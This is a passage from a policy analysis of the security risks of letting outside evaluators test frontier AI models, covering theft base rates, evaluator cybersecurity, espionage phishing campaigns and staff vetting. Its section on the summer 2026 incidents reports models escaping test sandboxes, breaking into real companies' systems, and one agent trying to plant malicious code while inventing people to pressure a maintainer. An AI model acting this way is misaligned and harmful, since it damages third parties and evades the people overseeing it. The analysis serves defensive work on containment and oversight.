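Outsiders got into Anthropic's own systems later in the year. In October, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) described how AI agents had reached the company's business systems through third-party software. Researchers at an outside group called Cathedral ran the agents. They saw some sales, personnel and IT data, including job offers and internal messages, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic said that they did not reach source code or model weights, that its monitoring had detected some of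 the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. Anthropic would need business software even if it never gave an evaluator access to a model.

### Why the lack of a known theft proves little

None of these cases involved the theft of weights through an evaluator. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in summer 2026 in which Claude models got onto the internet from an outside evaluator's test environment and broke into other people's systems, but nobody took the models. This record does not show that evaluators are safe.

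One reason is that theft can go unnoticed, because copying a file leaves the original in place. The public learned about LLaMA because someone posted it for anyone to download, and about the Mythos group because a participant talked to a journalist. An intelligence service would do neither. The known cases are therefore mostly the work of people who wanted attention or didn't mind it, and we can learn very little from them about thieves who would keep quiet.

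Even when a developer or an evaluator discovers a theft, the public may not hear of it. Evaluators usually work under non-disclosure agreements. A developer may also worry about how customers and investors will react, and an evaluator that has lost someone else's model may never get access to another. Mercor sent a letter in June to people whose personal information was affected, but the AI developers whose training methods might have leaked have published much less about what they lost.

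The biggest reason is that evaluators have rarely held weights that could be stolen. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no evaluator that had piloted even white-box access to a closed model.

A short record without thefts proves little. If evaluators had held a closed model's weights on ten separate occasions with no known theft, the theft rate could still be as high as 26% per occasion, at the usual 95% confidence level. (Ten is an invented number, and probably higher than the real one.) If only half of all thefts were ever discovered, that upper limit would rise to 52%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 occasions without a known theft, and confidence that any theft would have been discovered.

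Most outside evaluators only query a model, so there is more experience with that kind of access. The Mythos contractor incident is the closest thing to a publicly known leak from such testing. This is mildly reassuring about query access, but the reassurance doesn't extend to weights, which a thief would have much more reason to steal.

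## How good is the cybersecurity of institutes, contractors and nonprofits?

There is too little public evidence to rank government institutes, commercial contractors and nonprofits by how well they protect developers' material. Most of what outsiders can learn comes from failures. In summer 2026, models under test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and at Irregular reached real computer systems on the internet. Neither organisation is known to have lost a model, but their explanations of the incidents give rare public detail on how evaluators monitor their own systems.

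### What is known about each evaluator

AISI has a security team that monitors its research systems for unusual traffic. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute runs the AI agents it tests inside virtual machines (simulated computers) that it keeps separate from its other systems. AISI also urges organisations to require all their suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, a UK government-backed certificate in basic security. The report does not state which certificates AISI itself holds or how many people work on its security.

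As part of NIST, CAISI is subject to the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), which requires US agencies to run security programmes and report major incidents to Congress. CAISI is small, so it presumably relies on NIST for much of its IT. Its staff know how to attack AI systems, and worked with OpenAI to look for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, but defending their own network takes different skills.

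The leading AI developers hire Irregular, a company with offices in Israel and the US, to find out how well their models can hack. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August 2026, describes running thousands of simulated attacks before a model's release, usually within 48 to 72 hours. The company promised more manual review of what models do during tests and a dedicated team to challenge its own assumptions about security, but gave no dates for either.

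METR and Apollo Research handle some of the most valuable outputs that evaluators see. Both have used the reasoning of OpenAI's models in their tests since GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Anthropic also planned to give METR every transcript from its incidents at Irregular. When announcing this access, neither developer explained how the evaluators store the material or who can open it. A developer can ask those questions privately and write the answers into a contract, so this silence isn't evidence of poor security, but outsiders have to take the security on trust.

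An evaluator's own network security matters less if the developer supplies the equipment. In November 2026, the nonprofit Transluce said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff would spend six weeks at OpenAI's offices, using OpenAI's devices and infrastructure. OpenAI provides most of the cybersecurity in that arrangement and can also screen the staff.

### The incidents in summer 2026

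On August 4, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests at AISI and Irregular. In both cases, the models were trying to complete a hacking exercise that involved breaking into a simulated network to retrieve hidden data called a flag. The testers had reduced the models' safeguards. The two cases had different causes.

| | AISI | Irregular |
|---|---|---|
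| Internet access | On deliberately, so agents could download tools | Open by mistake |
| What the instructions said about it | Nothing on how agents could use it | That there was none |
| Dates of the known activity | July 25 to 28, 2026 | From April 2026 |
| Who noticed | AISI's security team | Anthropic, while reviewing old transcripts |
| Whose models | Anthropic's and OpenAI's | Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Meta's |

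AISI ran its exercise 122 times with seven models. It found 19 actions outside the limits of the test in ten of those runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were milder. It reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view, and it made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet.

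Several of AISI's own choices contributed. Faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to treat the exercise as unsolvable by the intended route. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, did not revisit that decision quickly enough. It was also not monitoring the agents as they worked. General security monitoring raised the alert on the morning of July 28 after detecting data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. Later that day it cut off all users' access to the models and briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, Out-Law reported.

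The open connection at Irregular went unnoticed for months. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a separate break-out in July, and found six in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. In four of those runs, the made-up target company shared its name with a real website. The models extracted logins from the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. OpenAI says its model exploited a real website in the same way, which it learned from Irregular on July 29.

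Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said that either of them could have caught the problem by checking the connection beforehand or watching the logs. Independent specialists were more critical of Irregular. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said that keeping models off the internet is a matter of "basic control measures". The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* noted that Irregular had not said how many incidents there were in total. The computer scientist Alan Woodward told The Record that an outside reader had no way to disprove anything in Irregular's account. AISI, by contrast, published counts, times and the names of the models, and planned an independent review by METR.

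AISI, the public body, was faster at detection and better at disclosure than Irregular, the company. But this compares only one institute with one company, and AISI had just 122 runs to search, while Irregular carries out many thousands.

**What did OpenAI require afterwards?** On August 4, OpenAI announced no new requirements for its partners but promised to review its approach in the following weeks, including how it handles requests for internet access, how partners look after login details and when a test must stop. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out stricter controls on the company's own research systems but none for outside evaluators.

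Anthropic acted sooner, pausing outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and asking every organisation running such tests with reduced safeguards to commit to a list of practices. Anthropic reported that the tests had resumed under those terms by August 31.

### Why a failure of containment is not a theft

Containing a model's actions within a test is different from preventing people from stealing the model. The agents at AISI and Irregular attacked other people's systems, but nobody used these containment failures to take weights, and Irregular found no evidence that any customer's systems or data had leaked. AISI reported that no agent had tried to break out of its virtual machine or attack the institute's other systems.

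Developers' own tests failed in similar ways, and in one case worse. In July, models being tested at OpenAI found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to escape a sealed test environment and then broke into Hugging Face. At Irregular, the models only had to use a connection that was already open. When Anthropic checked its internal tests, it found several badly configured environments that its models had used, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. The summer's incidents are therefore poor evidence that evaluators are less careful than the companies they test.

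Some of the weaknesses would still help a thief, such as logs that are hard to monitor. Cybersecurity tests fill the logs with attacks that the testers want the model to attempt, and Irregular complained that existing monitoring tools flag most of this legitimate activity as a problem. It said incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. A human intruder in the same environment would also be hard to spot among so many legitimate attacks.

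AISI's alert is more encouraging, because watching for data that leaves the network is also how an organisation would catch someone copying files. But the agents had been acting on the internet since July 25, and AISI noticed them because they used Tor. A thief who sent data over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. AISI told OpenAI about the incident only on August 3, six days after finding it. The delay did little harm because AISI had already shut off access to the models, but it would have mattered a lot if someone had stolen a login that still worked on the developer's side.

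The Irregular case also involved three competing developers in one faulty environment, so a fault that exposed data could have affected all three at once. The breach at Mercor may have affected its customers in the same way.

### Official bodies that hold other organisations' secrets

Government evaluators are new, but governments have long collected secrets from companies and individuals, and some agencies have protected those secrets badly. The closest parallel is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises more than a thousand US banks. Like an evaluator, it needs confidential information from the organisations it examines.

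In February 2025 Microsoft warned the OCC, a US bank regulator, of unusual activity in an administrative account. An intruder had been using the account to read staff email, including material on the financial condition of banks. The agency shut the intruder out within a day or so, and in April it notified Congress of a major incident. Banking Dive, citing Bloomberg, reported that the intruder had access to more than 100 email accounts and about 150,000 messages, going back some 21 months to May 2023.

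FISMA applied to the OCC throughout. The OCC (2025) told bank chief executives in a letter that it was bringing its email system into line with a federal security baseline and had tightened supervision of the contractors who managed the system. Rodney Hood, its acting head, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" in the OCC's public announcement. CAISI is also subject to FISMA, but that alone is weak evidence that its systems are secure.

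JPMorgan Chase then stopped sending the OCC information electronically, according to Banking Dive's source, and BNY and Bank of America reportedly paused some sharing too. Citi kept sharing because it had not routinely emailed classified information to the agency. Banks could still hand over paper or flash drives, but S&P Global Market Intelligence noted that these were less efficient.

An AI developer could react more strongly than the banks did, because most outside testing of models is voluntary, whereas banks have to submit to supervision. A serious breach at one institute could therefore lead developers to withhold access from it, and perhaps from other evaluators with better security.

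The US Office of Personnel Management suffered a much larger loss, which it disclosed in 2015. Intruders used a contractor's login to steal background investigation records covering about 21.5 million people. The government had gathered these records to decide whom to trust with its secrets.

These are two well-known failures among many agencies, so they are not enough to estimate how often government bodies lose secrets. They do show that being part of a government doesn't by itself make an evaluator secure.

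### How many breaches involve a third party?

The most widely used figure comes from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which found that third parties were involved in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier and 15% the year before that. Verizon analysed more than 22,000 breaches from October 2024 to November 2025, and counts an incident as a breach only if someone unauthorised definitely obtained data.

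It would be wrong to conclude that outside evaluators account for anything like half of a developer's risk. Verizon's definition of third-party involvement is broad. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* lists what it includes:

- A flaw in a supplier's software lets attackers into the organisation that uses it.
- Attackers break into a supplier that stores the organisation's data.
- Attackers break into a supplier and use its connection to get into the organisation.

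An evaluator that holds test results or has a login could be the supplier in either of the last two cases. But the 48% also includes breaches through other companies' software, which a developer would run even if it had never hired an evaluator. The figure is also a share of all breaches, not the chance that a given supplier causes one. A large company may have hundreds of suppliers and only a few evaluators.

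The report's data on how slowly suppliers fix known problems are more useful here. Only 23% of the third-party organisations it tracked had fully fixed missing or weak multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) on their cloud accounts. The organisations took almost eight months to fix half of the problems with weak passwords and badly set permissions. Excessive permissions apparently also let outsiders reach Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. Developers control the accounts they issue to evaluators, so they can fix this kind of weakness themselves by requiring a second proof of identity, limiting each login to one model and closing it when the test ends.

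### Do standards for evaluators cover security?

Under the EU's Code of Practice, evaluators must have proper information security to count as qualified. Most guidance written specifically for evaluators has aims other than security.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, publishes a standard called AEF-1 on the minimum conditions under which its members should work, including enough access and resources. SecureBio, a member that tests models for biological risks, helped write the standard and uses it to keep its assessments independent and transparent. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. These uses concern whether the public can trust an evaluator's findings. An independent evaluator could still have weak passwords, so a developer can't take adoption of AEF-1 as proof of good cybersecurity.

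OpenAI's May 2026 playbook has a similar gap. It covers how to design a test, what to report, and how to check whether a model cheated or held back, but it contains no requirements for the evaluator's own security. Two months later, OpenAI disclosed failures in its partners' test environments.

Other guidance comes from the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include large developers, and from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. The Forum described its members' practices for "rigorous, secure, and fit-for-purpose" assessments, so security is at least one of its stated aims. The government network focuses on the science of measuring what models can do.

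Anthropic's list of practices is much more specific. Evaluators should run cybersecurity tests in a sealed environment with no internet access by default, and check that it is sealed before every test. They should have the model try to escape under close supervision, confirm that the exercise is solvable, and tell the model what it may and may not do. A monitor should watch each run and end it if the model goes beyond what is allowed.

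Nearly all of these practices are about containment, but one would also make theft harder. The test environment should connect out only to the developer's interface for the model, and the keys to that interface should stay outside the environment, so that someone who broke into the test machines would find no key to copy. The practices apply only to cybersecurity tests, so an evaluator that studies deception or biological risks might hold a key to an equally sensitive model without having agreed to any of them.

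## Do foreign intelligence services target evaluators and academics?

Security researchers have linked hackers in China to phishing attacks on OpenAI's employees and on people who study AI policy. No public report appears to name an evaluator or a government AI safety institute as the target of a foreign intelligence service. The idea that spies target evaluators because of their work is therefore an inference from what evaluators hold and what has happened to people in similar jobs.

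### Why a spy service might want an evaluator's access

A spy service that broke into an evaluator working for several developers could query all of their unreleased models, perhaps with the safeguards off. It could also learn ways around those safeguards, many of which would probably work on the released versions too.

Some of what an evaluator knows would interest even a government with no plan to steal a model. A foreign state could use a confidential report on how well an unreleased model can attack computer networks to learn what its rivals will soon be able to do.

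Evaluators are also easy to approach, because many publish under their own names, list their email addresses and expect messages from strangers about their research. A nonprofit with a few dozen staff probably has a far smaller security team than Google does.

Most evaluators can only query a model. An engineer at the developer may be able to reach the weights, training code and data, and a large developer has many such engineers. An intelligence service that wanted a working copy of a model would get much more from one of these engineers than from a typical evaluator. The case for targeting evaluators is stronger if the service mainly wants to know what the models can do.

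### The emails to OpenAI's staff

In May 2024 Proofpoint, an email security company, found a phishing campaign aimed at fewer than ten people. All of them appeared to have a direct connection to one leading American AI organisation, which Proofpoint did not name. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), published that October, describes emails sent to a small number of OpenAI employees in May. The malware and the type of attachment match, and OpenAI credits Proofpoint for its picture of the email, so the two accounts almost certainly describe the same campaign.

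The attackers posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help with error messages. They attached a compressed file that, once opened, displayed a harmless list of errors while installing SugarGh0st, a program that lets an attacker control the computer, record keystrokes, take screenshots and copy files. They also wanted the recipients to put them in touch with "technical personnel", according to Proofpoint.

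OpenAI said that its security systems stopped the emails before they reached anyone's work inbox. The attackers also wrote to employees' personal accounts, and OpenAI did not say what happened to those messages. A company's filters don't normally cover personal email, so evaluators could also be vulnerable through their personal accounts.

The attackers' identity is less certain. Proofpoint found Chinese-language traces in the group's earlier campaigns but had no further intelligence to support an attribution. It thought the attackers were probably after non-public information about generative AI, but said it could not tie the campaign to a specific state objective with high confidence. OpenAI called the group a "suspected China-based adversary". Neither company named a government agency.

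Proofpoint described the targets as organisations in academia, private industry and government service. If some of the recipients were academics or officials who worked with OpenAI from outside, this would be the known case closest to an attack on evaluators. But OpenAI mentioned only its own employees, and Proofpoint did not publish the recipients' job titles.

### Attacks on policy experts

A 2026 campaign targeted people whose work is closer to that of outside evaluators. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) attributes it to TA419, a group that Proofpoint considers aligned with China. In February, TA419 posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an AI policy analyst at an American think tank for feedback on the military's use of Claude. From July 8, it sent emails posing as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and later as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker.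 The emails invited people to join an invented "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or to help with a Senate report on export controls (Mascellino, 2026, *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy*).

TA419's first message was harmless, but anyone who replied got a link to what looked like a Microsoft login page. The page sent Microsoft whatever the victim typed, in real time, so the login worked even for people who use a one-time code as a second proof of identity. TA419 then kept the session cookie, a small file that a website uses to recognize a user who has already logged in. Its software also ticked "Keep me signed in" so that the stolen session would last longer.

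An evaluator could easily fall for this, because evaluators regularly hear from developers' staff and a request for feedback on Claude from someone at Anthropic would seem routine. Requiring a one-time code would not have stopped the attack. Proofpoint recommends passkeys, which are tied to the real website and so don't work on a fake one.

There is no evidence that TA419 was trying to steal a model. Mascellino reports that Proofpoint thinks the campaign probably fed Chinese intelligence gathering on American AI policy. Otto (2026) reports in *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* that the research did not identify any victims, establish whether the attackers got into any accounts, or directly link the group to the Chinese government. China has repeatedly denied conducting cyber espionage.

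Spies were approaching academics and think tanks in much the same way long before AI policy became a subject of interest. The law firm Paul Hastings notes that Iranian and North Korean groups have posed as journalists to reach foreign policy experts, and that the Iranian groups have sometimes posed as scholars. In the best-documented recent success, in May 2025, someone posing as a US State Department employee persuaded Keir Giles, a British expert on Russia and a fellow at the think tank Chatham House, to create and hand over app-specific passwords. These let a program into an account without a second proof of identity. Citizen Lab's *Same Sea New Phish* (2026) describes the method as new to its researchers.

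Two months later TA415, another Chinese group, impersonated the chair of the US House committee on competition with China. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the group's targets worked mostly on trade and relations between the US and China. SecurityWeek identifies TA415 as Chengdu 404, a private government contractor in Chengdu.

| Date | Targets | Suspected origin | Strength of the link to a state |
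|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI employees | China | Moderate: traces of Chinese in earlier attacks, no agency named |
| May 2025 | Keir Giles | Russia | Weak: Google connected the attackers to Russia's foreign intelligence service "with low confidence", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russia Expert Falls Prey to Elite Hackers Disguised as US Officials* |
| June to August 2025 | Academics and foreign policy experts | Previously unknown group using lures about Iran | Unclear, according to the description in The Hacker News |
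| July and August 2025 | US government, think tanks and academics working on China | China | Strong: a named government contractor |
| February and July 2026 | AI policy experts at US think tanks, universities and law firms | China | Moderate: "China-aligned", with no direct link to the government |

Only the first and last of these campaigns were related to AI, and only the first targeted people who might have been able to access a model. The others show that several states' hackers will spend weeks talking to one expert whose main asset is knowledge, which makes it more plausible that they would do the same to an evaluator.

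### Would the public hear about an attack on an evaluator?

An attack on an evaluator might not become public. Much of the evidence in this section comes from Proofpoint, which sees mainly the email of organisations that use its products and which benefits from publicity about phishing. Security companies also tend to leave victims unnamed, so the universities in the TA419 campaign could include one whose staff test AI models, and no outsider would know. An evaluator that discovered an attack would also have much the same reasons to keep quiet as one that had lost a model.

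Nobody has published a case of a foreign intelligence service targeting outside evaluators of frontier AI models. This is weak evidence that evaluators are safe from spies, and it doesn't suggest that spies have targeted them. A developer deciding how much access to give evaluators should still assume that a capable state could take an interest in them.

### Official warnings

British officials have warned about academics more directly than about evaluators. On September 30, 2026, MI5, Britain's domestic security service, issued an "Espionage Alert" about the China General Technology Research Institute. MI5 said the institute paid for academic research, including work on AI, on behalf of China's state security service, and that more than 100 UK-based academics had contributed to its projects (AsiaOne, *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI*, 2026). China called the accusation "imaginary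 and purely fabricated" (Stan, *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’: China rejects MI5 espionage alert*, 2026).

Unlike breaking into someone's email, funding research gets academics to hand over their own work, which they may do openly and without knowing who ultimately pays for it. The alert matters because some academics also test closed models. A researcher with both a grant from such an institute and access to an unreleased model would have a conflict of interest that the developer needs to know about, even if the researcher had done nothing wrong.

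Spies also pose as recruiters. MI5 has warned for years about fake headhunters on LinkedIn who offer professionals paid consulting work and then ask for inside information. The group that attacked OpenAI's staff may have planned something similar, because OpenAI found that the group had asked ChatGPT for variations of a job recruitment message. An evaluator's public profile, which lists the developers it works with, would help anyone writing such a message.

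Two weeks after the alert, MI5's head, Ken McCallum, spoke of a fourfold increase in threats from hostile states such as Russia, Iran and China, and announced a new AI Threat Assessment Centre (Khanna, 2026, *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*). The fourfold figure covers hostile-state threats in general, so it doesn't measure the change in attacks on AI researchers.

Despite these warnings, a British spy chief has urged developers to open their labs and technologies to testing, as Associated Press' *British Spy Chief Warns of AI’s ‘Catastrophic Risks’ and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (2026) reported in December. Spy chiefs know more than most people about foreign espionage, so this is some evidence that the threat is manageable, though it doesn't settle how much access testers should get.

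### The insider at Google

An employee, Linwei Ding, committed the best-documented theft of secrets from an AI developer. His uploads of Google's confidential documents were discussed earlier as an example of capability reconstruction. After the jury's verdict in January 2026, the US Department of Justice announced that he had stolen the material to benefit the People's Republic of China, but half of that verdict has since been overturned.

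On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out former Google engineer Ding's seven convictions for economic espionage but left his seven for theft of trade secrets in place (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Both sets of charges concerned the same documents. For economic espionage, prosecutors also had to prove that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government, and Chhabria ruled that they had not presented enough evidence of this.

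In June, Chhabria had found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan, the company he was forming with a business partner in China, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). But nothing at the trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government. Chhabria wrote that by late 2023 Ding had at most "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that the judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

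On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day and two years of supervised release. He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He had faced up to 15 years on each espionage count. He is appealing his conviction, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported.

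The court in the Ding case found proof only of theft by an employee who wanted to start a business, though the case is often cited as Chinese espionage. It is still worrying for developers because a "feeble" thief kept copying documents for months at a company with far more security staff than any evaluator, and a trained intelligence officer would presumably do better. The case also supports the view that employees are more valuable targets than evaluators, few of whom ever see documents like the ones Ding took.

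### State conduct and nationality

In April 2025, before the trial, Chhabria also said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He was still unlikely to dismiss the charges at that stage, and the theft turned out to be real.

In an earlier case, the suspicion was unfounded. Anming Hu, a Chinese-born nanotechnology expert, was the first academic tried under a programme of the first Trump administration aimed at Chinese economic espionage. The FBI admitted in court that it had watched him for two years after he refused its request to spy for the US government. He faced six counts of wire fraud and false statements about research grants from NASA. The jury could not agree on any of them, and the judge then acquitted him. Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge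 acquits Anming Hu* quotes the judge as finding "no evidence" that Hu had intended to deceive NASA. The judge also noted that Hu had made no effort to hide his work in China.

For a developer worried about its evaluators, nationality is a poor substitute for facts about what a state has done. MI5's alert named an organisation and described who funded it, so a university or an evaluator can check, as part of vetting, whether a researcher has taken the organisation's money. This vetting would not stop phishing, in which the attacker uses the login of anyone who believes the email, and excluding Chinese-born researchers from an evaluation would not have protected Keir Giles's account.

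## How are evaluators' staff vetted?

Government evaluators put their staff through official background checks, but the depth varies widely, even between two jobs at the same institute. Private evaluators can't order such checks on their own. A developer that gives them access has to trust the evaluator's own checks or screen the people itself, as OpenAI may do with Transluce's staff.

### What vetting can and can't find

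The simplest vetting compares what people say about themselves with records of their identity, past jobs and criminal convictions. Deeper vetting looks for reasons someone might betray an employer, such as debts, foreign ties or a second job with a rival. Foreign ties are hard to define. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), which is about how AI companies should screen foreign staff, points to a test in the US rules on exporting weapons technology. The test is whether someone has "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, or business and financial ties.

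These checks cover only a person's past, so someone can pass them all and still sell secrets two years later, or give them up because a foreign government has threatened their relatives. Repeating the checks helps only if there is something new to find. Vetting also does little to prevent honest mistakes, such as Keir Giles handing over his passwords.

False alarms are another problem, because spies are rare. In an invented example, 10 of 10,000 applicants are spies, and a check catches half of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The check flags five spies and about 500 honest people, so 99% of those flagged are innocent. An evaluator that rejected everyone flagged would lose many good researchers, and one that cleared them after a short interview would probably clear some of the spies too.

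Deep vetting also creates records that others may want to steal, as happened at the US Office of Personnel Management. A small nonprofit that asked its staff about their debts and foreign relatives would have to protect the answers.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, according to the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Its non-technical staff have to meet the civil service's nationality rules. The same page explains that the level of security vetting depends on the job and that some jobs need none. The British government has four main levels of check:

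| Level | What it covers | Recent UK residence usually needed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | Identity, right to work, recent jobs, unspent criminal convictions | None listed |
| Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) | Adds police and security service records, mainly for links to terrorism | 2 years or more |
| Security Check (SC) | Adds finances | 2 years or more |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Adds long interviews and a close look at finances, private life and foreign contacts | 10 years or more |

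*Misuse Red Team*, an AI Security Institute job notice that closed on September 30, 2026, requires a criminal record check and the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS). It states a "strong preference" for people who could get Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) clearance but doesn't require it. The team looks for ways around the safeguards on frontier models, and the institute advertises access to several of those models before release. Unless the institute does more vetting than it advertises, a researcher could join the team without anyone having examined their debts or foreign ties. Even CTC is meant to screen out terrorists, who are not the most likely people to steal an AI model.

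AISI asks for much more vetting when the work is more sensitive. *Research Scientist*, an AISI notice for a job on chemical and biological risks, requires Developed Vetting (DV), and the successful candidate must keep that clearance to keep the job. The notice also limits who may apply, although AISI often encourages applicants of any nationality.

The lower standard for the red team lets AISI hire from a larger pool. Requiring DV for every technical job would exclude most people who had moved to Britain in the past ten years, and AISI competes for AI researchers with companies that have no such rule.

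### NIST and its guest researchers

In the US, CAISI, now called CAISSI, is the industry's main contact in government for testing commercial systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It works among NIST staff and guest researchers. *Strengthening Disclosure Requirements and Assessing Training Could Improve Research Security* (2023), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, examined how those staff and researchers were vetted. The audit's data predate CAISI, so they show the vetting system it inherited, not how it now applies the rules.

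NIST's own researchers had to disclose their income and outside positions, and needed permission to join any programme that a foreign government funded. Each year NIST also worked with about 2,500 guest researchers, whom it calls associates. Around 800 of them were foreign nationals, and NIST vetted these much more closely than it vetted the Americans.

A research security team reviewed each foreign associate before arrival and again every year. It asked who had employed and funded them, what they would work on, what sensitive information they could access and how they had met the NIST employee sponsoring them. It also used a screening system that draws on intelligence and law enforcement records. Separately, the associates went through fingerprint, terrorism and immigration checks.

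Between fiscal years 2020 and 2022, NIST reviewed about 1,900 foreign associates and rejected two, both because of their links to foreign governments. It rated ten more as medium to high risk, all of them Chinese citizens. The screening system found nothing worrying about any of the ten, but NIST took precautions in every case, most often by giving its own employees security training. GAO's figures can't show whether NIST rejected so few people because hardly any risky ones applied or because the review missed them.

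American associates had no such review. NIST asked for little more than their employer and education, and didn't ask whether a foreign government was paying them. Their background checks depended on how long they stayed. Those staying less than 30 days had a fingerprint check and a constant escort, while stays of more than six months required inquiries into five years of jobs, homes and education. GAO thought this left a gap, and cited a former Harvard professor whom a court had sentenced that April for lying about his ties to a Chinese recruitment programme. NIST agreed with GAO's recommendation that it ask Americans for the same disclosures.

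In early 2026, NIST restricted after-hours access to its laboratories for all non-citizens, according to Boulder Reporting Lab's *Representatives press NIST for answers on limits to international researchers* (2026). Without putting it in writing, managers then told staff that non-citizens could stay for only three years, counting time already served. Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026) reported that reviews would begin in late March with people from six "high-risk" countries, including China, Russia and Iran, and extend to Britons and Canadians by the end of the year.

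NIST seems to have backed down. On March 6, its acting director, Craig Burkhardt, wrote to researchers that there was no ban on associates from any country and no limit on how long they could stay. But Boulder Reporting Lab (2026) found that NIST had not restored the contracts it had shortened, and that some foreign researchers were leaving anyway. Burkhardt added that NIST was still reviewing its security rules, so they could change again.

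Most of these reports came from physicists, so the effect on CAISI is unclear. But CAISI would struggle with such a limit. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the US in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Many of them are now citizens, but a rule against non-citizens would still exclude a good part of the field.

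### Nonprofits and universities

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most US background investigations, investigates people who work for the executive branch or on its behalf. A nonprofit or university needs a government body to sponsor the check, usually because its staff are doing government work. Britain has a similar arrangement. The Alan Turing Institute, a research charity for data science and AI, has advertised a job for which candidates must be eligible for Developed Vetting (DV), a UK security clearance, with government defence and security partners doing the first screening.

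A private evaluator without a sponsor can still call references, pay a company to search criminal records, and ask staff who else funds them. *Safeguarding International Science Research Security Framework* (Strouse, Wood and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's own method for others to use. It presents the method as a security review, not an investigation, and says that organisations of any size can adapt it. An evaluator could use the guide's forms and checklists to compare a researcher's stated affiliations with their publications and funding. But the evaluator would lack NIST's access to intelligence records, so it would probably miss anyone who lied carefully.

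California law makes some of this vetting harder. An employer that pays an outside firm for an investigative report on a candidate must disclose what the inquiry covers, get written permission and offer the candidate a copy. The law doesn't forbid checking for foreign influence, but Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can stop companies from doing it, because a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't be shared with the candidate. A spy who read the report would learn what the employer knows.

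A presidential memorandum from June 2026 may help developers get around this. It directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies protect their models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting". Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive findings and give the company only a recommendation. The article describes the help as being for AI companies, so a nonprofit might benefit only if a developer asked for the nonprofit's staff to be checked.

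American academics who apply for federal research grants already have to list their other research funding, and a 2022 law bars grants for projects whose key researchers belong to a hostile foreign recruitment programme. A developer could ask for the same disclosures before giving an academic access to a model. These would reveal conflicts of interest that the academic reported honestly, but not a funder the academic was hiding or a foreign state's role that the academic didn't know about.

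### When the developer approves the evaluator's staff

OpenAI must review and approve each member of Transluce's staff before they start work at OpenAI's offices, and it can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also recommends vetting for such work, along with contracts that impose a cooling-off period, which could stop an evaluator from going straight from one developer's offices to a job at a rival. Vetting people before they start would not detect that risk.

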